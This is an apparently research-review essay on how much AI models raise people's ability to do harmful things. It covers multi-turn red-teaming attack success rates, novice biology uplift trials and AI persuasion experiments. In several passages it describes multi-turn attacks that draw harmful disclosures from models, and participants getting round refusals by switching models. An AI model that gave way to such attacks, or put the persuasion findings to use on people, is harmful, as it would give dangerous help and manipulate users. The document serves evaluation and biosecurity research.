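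Li and colleagues found that about 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. This doesn't establish whether those attacks needed more than one turn, because testers who were free to continue had little reason to search for a single message that would have worked. Li and colleagues suggest restricting testers to one turn as future work.

### Whether severity rises too

In a success rate, a vague hint counts the same as a complete set of instructions. If longer conversations drew out harmful material that was more serious as well as more frequent, the success rate would understate the danger. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, concluded that this happens. They gave 989 requests about topics such as fraud and market manipulation to nine open models with up to 72 billion parameters.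 When the first reply was not a harmful disclosure, an attacking model continued the conversation for up to five rounds.

Three other models graded each reply as a refusal, a safe alternative or a harmful disclosure, and rated the severity of any disclosure. With the settings that Dimino and colleagues used, the score for one reply is

score = 0.5 × S − 0.5 × H × w × g − 0.1 × D

S is the share of graders that detected a safe alternative, and H is the share that detected a harmful disclosure. The severity weight w is 1/3 for low, 2/3 for medium and 1 for high, averaged over the graders that detected harm. g lowers the penalty by up to 20% if the reply includes a legal or ethical disclaimer, and D measures disagreement among the graders, from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0 if all three graders classify it as one. A unanimous harmful disclosure without a disclaimer scores about −0.17 at low severity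 and −0.5 at high severity. The published figure is the average score over all requests.

Success rates rose for every model. The largest increase was for Nemotron-3-Nano, from 53.3% on the first message to 95.9% by the fifth round, while its average score worsened from −0.211 to −0.266. Dimino and colleagues interpret the worsening scores as evidence that disclosures became more severe, but the average also worsens when harmful disclosures become more common without becoming more severe.

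A rough check suggests that disclosures did not become more severe in later rounds. If Nemotron-3-Nano's score had worsened in proportion to its success rate, it would have reached about −0.38. Across the nine models, the score never worsened by a larger proportion than the success rate rose. Disclosures in later rounds may even have been milder on average, though the check is imprecise because safe alternatives and disagreement among graders also affect the score. Counts of low, medium and high ratings in each round would show directly whether severity rose, but Dimino and colleagues report only the combined score.

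Each conversation also ended at the first harmful disclosure, so no request could lead to a second, more serious disclosure. Because only failed requests continued, the cumulative success rate could not fall. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether severity rises with the length of a conversation.

### From getting a reply to uplift

All of these studies measure how well safeguards hold, which is different from uplift. The relation between the two is easy to write down. Suppose that someone attempting a harmful task has a chance A of getting a harmful reply from the model. With that reply they complete the task with probability q, and without it they do as well as they would have done without the model, with probability p₀. Their overall chance of success is

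p₁ = A × q + (1 − A) × p₀

and the uplift, as a difference in success rates, is

p₁ − p₀ = A × (q − p₀)

Even if adaptation caused all of GPT-5.4's rise from 2.74% to 24.68%, it would have increased only A. Uplift would be nine times as large if q − p₀ stayed the same, but it would still be zero if q − p₀ were zero. That difference is zero if the reply adds nothing to what the person could have found online, or if they cannot carry out what it describes. It is negative if the reply is wrong and they believe it. A request to swear involves no harmful task to complete. Estimating q − p₀ requires comparing people who attempt a real task with the model and people who attempt it without.

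## Novices using a model on written and coding tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared people with and without models on written questions and coding exercises in biology. Refusals, bad advice and users' own mistakes all affected the scores, so the trial estimates p₁ − p₀ directly, but only for knowledge and design, because participants did no laboratory work.

### How the trial worked

The trial had 57 participants in two groups. Ten had mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as degrees in English, film or communications. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each to one condition, and most completed a single long task.

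The questions came from eight task sets. Participants had up to 90 minutes for a question from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and up to 13 hours for Long-Form Virology, a six-part design problem. Every 30 minutes they submitted their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it.

Participants in the model condition could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once an hour they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a long report. The control group had ordinary web search with Google's AI summaries turned off. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores reflect what people could do with mid-2025 models.

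### What the scores show

The table gives average scores. "Best" is the highest-scoring single model, and "average" is the mean over the models tested. The paper presents its remaining scores only in charts, and some task sets had no expert group.

| Task set | Time limit | Novices without a model | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
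| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |
| LAB-Bench | 1.5 hours | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 hours | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best), 10.7% (average) |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |
| One coding task from ABC-Bench | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |

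Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 12 more correct answers per 100 and a risk ratio of about 3.4 rather than the published 4.16. The risk ratio varies by task set, from 5.4 on the VCT and 4.0 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test to 0.9 on Long-Form Virology.

The control group scored 5.1% on the VCT, which is within the range expected from guessing (0.1% to 6.7%, depending on the number of statements). Ninety minutes of web searching apparently helped these participants very little with the questions.

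Because a partly correct selection scores zero, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many additions or removals would turn each answer into the correct one. On all three tests marked this way, participants with models were closer to the correct answer at every checkpoint.

The test conditions favoured the novices over the experts. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. A novice with a model may well outperform an unaided virologist who has less time, but the trial does not show who would do better with equal time.

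Long-Form Virology was the only task set on which models brought no gain. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper the task was based on, and they suggest that this changed the task from finding information to reading it. That is plausible, because a model's ability to find documents adds little when participants already have the key one. The result shows how much uplift depends on what the control group has.

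The coding result is based on very few people. The researchers planned for 15 participants per coding task. If they marked this task as pass or fail, the averages match seven successes out of nine with models and one out of six without. Both groups scored zero on another of the three coding tasks.

### Why people got less than the models could give

On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, novices who could use several models scored 42.2%, while the best model alone scored 60.5%. The novices would have scored higher by copying that model's answer to every question.

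The best model is a demanding standard, though, because the researchers identified it after marking the answers, and novices did not know which model it would be. Someone who pasted each question into whichever model was open would score closer to the average model. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the assisted novices matched that average almost exactly.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, assisted novices scored higher than the best model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the value of interaction on open-ended tasks, but they list these questions as single-choice. The trial used only 18 of the questions, so the novices' lead of 27.8% to 21.1% amounts to roughly one question, or five correct answers against about four. The team also stopped collecting data on this set early because a few participants had found some of the questions online.

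Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants often relied on the models too little. They found that 83.1% of participants with models tried to verify what a model told them, and 51.9% expressed doubt about which model's answer to trust. But novices have few ways to check an answer well. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a report on a laboratory trial, adds that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete reply, or know what to ask next.

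*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) uses ordinary exam questions to show in more detail where accuracy is lost. The experiment tested two models, GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, on 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. It also included 650 online workers, who answered some questions alone and others after a conversation with one of the models.

Using a model helped participants far more often than it hurt them. Some participants answered each question on their own before consulting the model. They then corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. But in mathematics, people working with GPT-4o scored significantly below GPT-4o alone.

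Chang, Anderson and Hofman then looked at questions that GPT-4o, working alone, had answered correctly in all 50 trials. In more than 300 conversations about these questions, the person still ended up with a wrong answer. The person ignored a correct reply in 36% of those conversations, the model never gave a clear answer in 43%, and it gave a wrong one in 21%. Most of these failures therefore came from what people asked. In 69% of the failed conversations, the person's first message did not closely restate the question, and such messages often left out information needed to solve it.

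People's wording sometimes helped too. When people correctly answered questions that a model working alone almost always got wrong, the model had supplied the right answer in nearly half of the conversations.

The gap between the two models was also smaller when people used them. GPT-4o alone scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama alone, but people using GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher than people using Llama, or 5 points if they had first tried the question themselves. If the same holds for dangerous tasks, a large gain in a model's benchmark score may bring a much smaller gain in what its users can do. However, the workers earned only ten cents per correct answer, and someone with a serious purpose would probably take more care.

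This pattern is also common outside biology. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Where the AI was stronger than the person, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

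Trusting a model too much can also reduce accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on more than 420 people working with GPT-5-mini, which scored about 19 points higher than they did on average. Showing people the model's two likeliest answers improved their accuracy when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. The best method of combining human and model answers scored only 0.4 points higher than the model alone. In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people missed a chance to benefit from the AI 3.9% of the time and were misled by it 1.7% of the time. Both mistakes come from being unable to tell good answers from bad ones.

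Uplift can therefore grow without any change in the model, as people learn how to question it and when to trust it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies. One complained that such studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they will use it after a few more years of practice. Both matter when deciding whether to release a model, because people will keep using it as they improve.

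On a test with ready-made questions, the score a model gets on its own is a reasonable estimate of what a practised user could reach with it. It is a poorer estimate for a real project, where users have to frame the questions themselves.

### When a task arrives in pieces

People may lose some accuracy because of a weakness in the models. They rarely state everything a model needs in their first message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the details arrive gradually.

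Researchers took tasks that models do well when they receive all the instructions at once, such as writing a short program or a database query, and split the instructions into pieces. In one arithmetic problem about a child making snowballs, the first message asked only how long it would take before he was ready for a snowball fight. Later messages supplied how many he needed, how fast he made them and how fast they melted. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

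The average score across 15 models and six kinds of task fell from about 90% with complete instructions to 65% when the instructions came in pieces. Every model did worse, even in conversations of only two turns. The abstract gives the average drop as 39%, but a fall from 90% to 65% is only 28% of the starting score. The 39% is probably an average of the proportional drops for individual models and tasks.

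The models often guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early and kept building on it after later messages had shown it to be wrong. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation repeatedly and compared the best and worst runs. The best runs were only slightly worse than the best runs with complete instructions, but the gap between best and worst was much larger. A user who started several conversations could therefore still get a good result from one of them, if they could recognise it.

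It is unclear how much of this would happen to real users. Laban and colleagues think their experiment understates the problem because their simulated user always supplied all the necessary information eventually, which real people may not do. But *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated user also never corrected a model's mistaken assumptions. The same paper attributes most of the loss to a mismatch between what users write and what models take them to mean. Adding a step that rewrote the user's messages to make the goal clear recovered much of the lost performance.

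An experienced user can do something similar manually by gathering all the details into one message and starting a new conversation. A novice may not know which details matter, so the loss is likely to fall mainly on novices. This is another reason well-written test prompts can overstate what novices could achieve.

Spreading a harmful request over many turns may also involve a trade-off. Safeguards sometimes weaken as a conversation grows longer, which raises A, the chance of getting a harmful reply. If the answers also get worse, q falls, and the uplift A × (q − p₀) could rise or fall. Laban and colleagues tested harmless tasks, and the multi-turn attack studies did not measure whether the answers worked, so neither shows which effect is larger.

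### Weak points of the biology trial

Zhang and colleagues had about half as many participants as the median study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, which had 110. Only ten novices answered the written questions. Each worked both with and without models, so differences in ability between people cannot explain the gap between the two conditions. But ten people provide little evidence of how much other novices would gain.

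Participants also did not alternate between conditions at random. They chose their tasks from a shared spreadsheet, so they could in principle have saved easier questions for one condition. Anything they learned from a model could have helped them later when they worked without one, which would make the measured uplift too small. Most received an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers note that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persevere with a difficult question when they had no model, which could have made the measured uplift too large.

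Participants knew which condition they were in, because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. Those who expected the models to help may have tried harder when they had them. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed described this as a general problem for uplift studies. Whether it counts as a bias depends on the research question, since people outside a trial also have expectations about AI.

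Some of the novices had relevant experience. One participant in the control group mentioned past laboratory work, and several people had experience evaluating models or writing prompts. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought experience with AI matters, and expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI but possibly much more for the same person six months later.

None of these weaknesses is likely to account for a rise from 5.1% to 27.7% on the VCT, but they make the size of the effect uncertain. The effect may also not carry over to other kinds of written work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) had 527 non-experts write complete attack plans instead of answering questions, and found material uplift for radiological weapons but none for biological ones.

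### What the 89.6% figure measures

The trial's second widely repeated number is about safeguards. Scale AI, which ran the trial with SecureBio, says in its summary that nearly 90% of participants indicated "no meaningful barriers" to obtaining information with both peaceful and harmful uses, but the measurement behind this statement is much weaker.

After each task, participants wrote a paragraph or more about how it had gone. A language model labelled a note "jailbreak difficulty" if the writer reported struggling with refusals or safety filters. It applied the label in 10.4% of cases, and the 89.6% is the remainder. The suggested topics for the notes included times when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating, but not safeguards. The 89.6% would include a participant who met a refusal, switched to another model and never wrote about it, as well as one whose questions never triggered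 a safeguard.

The figure does not seem to be a share of people, either. The smallest total that fits all the percentages Zhang and colleagues report for these labels in the model condition is 77, but the whole trial had only 57 participants. The researchers probably counted some people more than once, perhaps once for each task set each person worked on. If so, the label applied in 8 of 77 cases.

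When the team gave Long-Form Virology to four models with no human user, safeguards led two of them to refuse most or all of the prompts. Participants had several models to choose from, so they could try another if one refused.

The test scores are better evidence that safeguards made little difference to these participants. If the models had refused most of their questions, they could hardly have scored 41.3% on a test about human pathogens. The platform automatically recorded participants' messages to the models, except those to Deep Research. If it also kept the replies, counting the refusals would show how often safeguards blocked participants.

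## Novices using a model in a biology laboratory

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial answered questions and wrote code, but making a biological weapon also takes practical work with living cells and laboratory equipment. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, tested novices on that kind of work in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial is the largest public one of its kind. Most of the few earlier studies had ten participants or fewer, or were short.

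### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and models. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August.

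The model group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that can block answers about hazardous biology. The chance of getting a reply, A in the uplift formula A × (q − p₀), should therefore be close to 1, although trained refusals may still have blocked some requests. This means the trial mostly measures q − p₀, how much a reply helps someone who receives it.

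The control group could read online forums and use search engines, videos and textbooks, but network filters blocked language models. Neither group could ask outsiders for help.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three form the "core sequence", which models the essential steps from a genetic sequence to a virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

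### Completion rates

The table gives the share of each group that completed each task and the share that reached a milestone the researchers had set for partial success. Several of the completion rates are calculated from differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Completed, internet only | Completed, with models | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
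| Liquid handling | 77.6% | 81.8% | – | – |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | – | – |

The main result, in the last row, is that four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (risk ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). If two more people with models had finished, the model group would have had the higher completion rate.

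The models appear to have helped most with cell culture, where the model group succeeded more often and about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance in the full group (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 79.7% of the model group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the others (P = 0.025). That second result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested only for a benefit, not for harm, made no correction for testing several tasks, and excluded people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

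The model group's lead in virus production came partly from cell culture, which participants had to succeed at before they could attempt to produce a virus. More of the model group passed this step. Among participants who passed it, 14 of 53 with models produced the virus (26%), compared with 9 of 42 without (21%). The risk ratio for these participants is about 1.2, compared with 1.5 for the full groups.

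### How progress can improve when completion does not

Suppose 60 of 100 people reach the last step of a task without a model, 75 of 100 reach it with one, and one in ten of those who reach it in either group succeeds. With the model, 15 more people reach the last step, but on average only 1.5 more succeed, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect. The gain would be even smaller if the people who needed the model to get that far were less likely to pass the last step.

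Hong and colleagues looked for such partial effects in two ways. One was a statistical model of all five tasks, which they fitted after seeing how few people had finished. It assumes that having a language model has a similar effect on each task, so data from tasks with many successes inform the estimates for tasks with few. They estimated that, on a typical task of this kind, people with a language model were 1.42 times as likely to succeed as people without one (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

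The same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, where the observed ratio was 0.79. Only nine people finished that sequence, so the analysis gives their results little weight and the other data raise the estimate. The pooled figures are therefore less reliable if a gain in growing cells does not carry over to assembling DNA.

The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead on 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the count as 16 out of 17.

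The 22 steps aren't independent. Everyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the third, so an early lead carries forward, and the same people attempted all four tasks. If the steps were independent, a result this lopsided would happen by chance about once in 180,000 trials. A better measure uses each person's furthest step. For each task, the researchers estimated an odds ratio for getting at least as far as a given step, assuming the ratio was the same at every step. The estimated probability that it was above 1 ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This is fair evidence of a benefit, though much weaker than 21 out of 22 independent steps would be.

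The assumption suits some tasks better than others. In cell culture, the odds ratio is about 1.7 at the milestone and 1.8 at completion. In cloning, it falls from 1.3 at the milestone to 0.8 at completion. A single odds ratio for cloning would hide that the model group was ahead at the milestone but behind at completion, although the numbers are small enough for this to be chance.

Partial-progress scores also depend on which steps the researchers count. Seven of the 22 steps required only that participants report starting a task or request some materials, whether or not they were the right ones. A lead for the model group on these steps shows that models helped people start, which matters less for safety than helping them produce something. The milestone for virus production was harder to reach than success itself. Ten people with models reached the milestone, while 14 completed the task.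 The two criteria measured different things, and the researchers had loosened the criterion for success after the trial, before they knew who was in which group.

### What the low completion rates did to the trial

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The planners assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence, which would have given the trial 90% power with about 75 people in each group. Only 6.6% of the control group completed it. At that rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a completion rate of 12.4% in the model group (an odds ratio of 2) and about 73% power to detect a rate of 17.5% (an odds ratio of 3). It would therefore probably have missed a near doubling of the success rate.

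The study could still rule out a large effect. The 95% interval for the difference in completion runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, and its upper end is far below the 21.6-point gain that the planners had assumed.

Forecasters had also expected more participants to complete the core sequence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% would complete the sequence without models and 27% with them. Superforecasters were closest to the actual results, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest from them, with 30% and 40%, although the groups are too small for a firm ranking.

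The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%. So these forecasters treated success in the laboratory as relevant to the risk of an outbreak but did not expect the risk to rise in proportion.

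### Why the models helped so little

By the time of the trial, the best models outscored experts on the Virology Capabilities Test and similar benchmarks. In the trial, more than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture, which requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy. This counts against a common explanation for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results, which is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that text cannot teach. Hong and colleagues describe the control group's success rate as much higher than anticipated, although their planning simulations had assumed 53%.

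The simulations greatly overestimated success at cloning. They assumed that 58.5% of people would succeed without models and 85.5% with them, the largest gain for any core task. The actual rates were 18.4% without models and 15.6% with them. Much of cloning is planning on a computer, where a model ought to be useful, but the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group first requested materials sooner than the control group but requested the right ones at a similar rate.

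In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out where people had failed. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials for cloning requested the right pieces of DNA. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the practical work looked like the main obstacle.

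But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four chose the right pieces but a method that could not join them. The other 29 could have succeeded at the practical step, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41% rather than 21%. The recount also means that one of the partial-progress steps gave people credit for a choice they had not really made.

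If all 60 had planned correctly and then succeeded at that 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed cloning, or 32% of the model group against 18.4% of the control group. This estimate is generous, because the people who planned well were probably more capable in the laboratory too. Wrong advice also explains low success better than low uplift, because the control group faced the same choices without any models and slightly more of them finished. The recount does show that many of the cloning failures began before the practical work.

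Novices are poorly equipped to catch such mistakes, and many participants seem to have noticed them only after spending days on an attempt that could not work, if at all.

Participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). About 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. The 40% figure may be too high because the researchers could not count images sent to Claude. Participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Nobody tested whether better training in using the models would have raised the success rate.

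Both groups most often named YouTube as a helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. This ranking may slightly understate how helpful the models were, since participants who found them helpful could split their answers among several products. But YouTube's usefulness helps explain the low uplift, because the control group had it too. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think the models were helping less, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

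### What the trial leaves open

Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, gave people separate tasks instead of one continuous project, and simplified the cloning. Someone working alone would have to find a place to work, buy supplies and use the product of each stage in the next, so the completion rates probably overstate what novices could do on their own. The effect on uplift is less clear, because a model might also help with planning and purchasing. The rule against studying at home may have held participants back, and eight weeks may have been too short for the harder tasks.

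The trial also did not test experienced biologists, who would be better at spotting wrong answers and might gain more or less than novices. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that studies of experts will be substantially harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

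The most obvious limitation is the age of the models. Righetti proposes running a trial about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores still correspond to what people can do. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark, and took four people more than a year. He argues that people who can run such trials are scarcer than money.

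No comparable trial of novices with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the available evidence comes from testing the models without human users. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better than the older models did. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. Both improvements would matter most to novices, who write worse prompts and catch fewer errors.

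Newer models still make mistakes when planning a whole experiment. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark of planning for molecular cloning, GPT-6 Astra produced an acceptable plan for 27.0% of the tasks that required a full protocol. With ten attempts at each, it solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once, but a user would have to recognise the plan that worked. Most of the mistakes were near misses that an experienced molecular biologist would catch with routine checks but a beginner would probably miss.

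Other recent tests come closer to daily laboratory work but still leave out the human user. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in interpreting raw experimental data, on the grounds that benchmarks built from published images may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to work alone through a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. A simulation can show whether a model chooses the right next step, but not whether a novice could carry it out.

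Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat of the Active Site trial would find. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the model group to complete the core sequence with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. A rise from 5.2% to 7% would mean only one or two more people in a group of 77, so a repeat of the same size could not detect it.

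## Persuasion by a single message and by conversation

In the biology trials, participants used a model to attempt a task, and anyone with harmful intentions would still have had to act on what they learned. In a persuasion experiment, the model tries to influence the participants, so researchers can directly measure the outcome, which is a change in what participants believe or do. They can therefore measure the effects of a single message and a conversation on the same scale, often with very large samples.

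### A direct comparison

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Conversations had to last at least two turns and could last up to ten. They averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants would have received the same pay for leaving after two turns. Other participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

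GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) further in conversation than with a single message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) further. This implies that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A single-message test would therefore have captured roughly two-thirds of the persuasive effect these two models had in conversation.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o on their opinions remained. This figure doesn't show whether the conversation's advantage over the single message also lasted.

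Conversation's advantage also applies only to people who hold the conversation. If 1.5 times as many people would read a message as would talk to a chatbot, the two methods would shift opinion by about the same amount in total. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey that now covers studies up to October 2025, describes an estimate that chatbots persuade about as well per person as video advertisements made by humans. According to the same estimate, the cost of getting voters to talk to a chatbot currently limits its large-scale use.

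### Adaptation or a larger dose

A conversation lasts longer than a 200-word message, contains more text and more factual claims, and makes people write replies, which may hold their attention. It also lets the model respond to what people say, which is the only one of these differences that is adaptation.

An extra group of participants could separate adaptation from exposure. Each would receive the model's side of somebody else's conversation, one message at a time, and would write replies that the model never saw. This is called a yoked control. It keeps the turns, words and claims the same but removes the model's ability to respond. If M, Y and C are the average effects of the single message, the yoked conversation and the real conversation, then

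C − M = (Y − M) + (C − Y)

where Y − M is the effect of longer exposure and C − Y is the effect of adaptation. The control isn't perfect, because a reply to an objection that the reader never raised would seem odd. That could lower Y and make adaptation look more important than it is. Matching each reader with a conversation that began from a similar opinion would reduce the problem.

The experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had no such group, but they provide indirect evidence that the amount of information matters a lot. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, did worse than the plain instruction.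 Giving the model personal information, such as the participant's starting opinion and reasons, added only 0.43 points on average. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

One result suggests that adaptation matters too. The researchers trained a second model to predict, from the conversation so far, which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most. Choosing replies this way made two Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation. Across the experiments, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, so the added claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest may have come from suiting the reply to the person, but the second model may also have picked arguments that would have worked on anyone. For commercial models, the average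 gain was only 0.63 points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence on volume because the researchers limited how much a model could write. Participants discussed UK policy issues by text with either a model or a human, without being told which. The models' replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately. In one condition, the researchers held the replies to about 55 words and delayed them by about 92 seconds, to match expert human debaters.

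The limits left the model nearly as many chances to adapt, with an average of 6.4 turns instead of 6.5, but reduced the persuasive effect by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5), or almost a third. The model wrote about 350 words per conversation instead of about 1,900, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12.

If the loss of claims caused the whole drop, each doubling in the number of claims added about 2.6 points. At that rate, a conversation with 2.2 to 2.6 times as many claims as a 200-word message would account for the entire lead in the earlier experiments. A seven-turn conversation could easily contain that many, so the number of claims could explain the lead, though this is not proven.

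The limits on length and speed may have weakened adaptation as well, since a 55-word reply leaves little room to answer an objection. Participants rated the limited model's arguments about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, with a similar drop in how much they said they learned from it and a drop of about 7 points in how understood they felt. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

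*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) varied adaptation more directly, in a much smaller experiment. Twenty-four people each held four conversations in a virtual-reality headset with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received heart-rate and pupil measurements for each turn and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements (53%) and in 12 of 46 without them (26%).

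More text cannot explain this difference, because the replies were of similar length and the conversations with measurements were slightly shorter. But the chatbot was also more assertive when it had the measurements. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them. The chatbot without measurements also had no instructions to adapt, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the measurements from that of the instructions. Giving the chatbot another person's measurements with the same instructions would show whether it gained from information about the person or only from arguing in a different style.

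### Studies that found no advantage

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no evidence that interacting with readers or tailoring a message to them was more persuasive than a single generic message. According to Noels and colleagues, the interactive groups had a six-turn chat in which the model either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that uses questions to help people find their own reasons to change.

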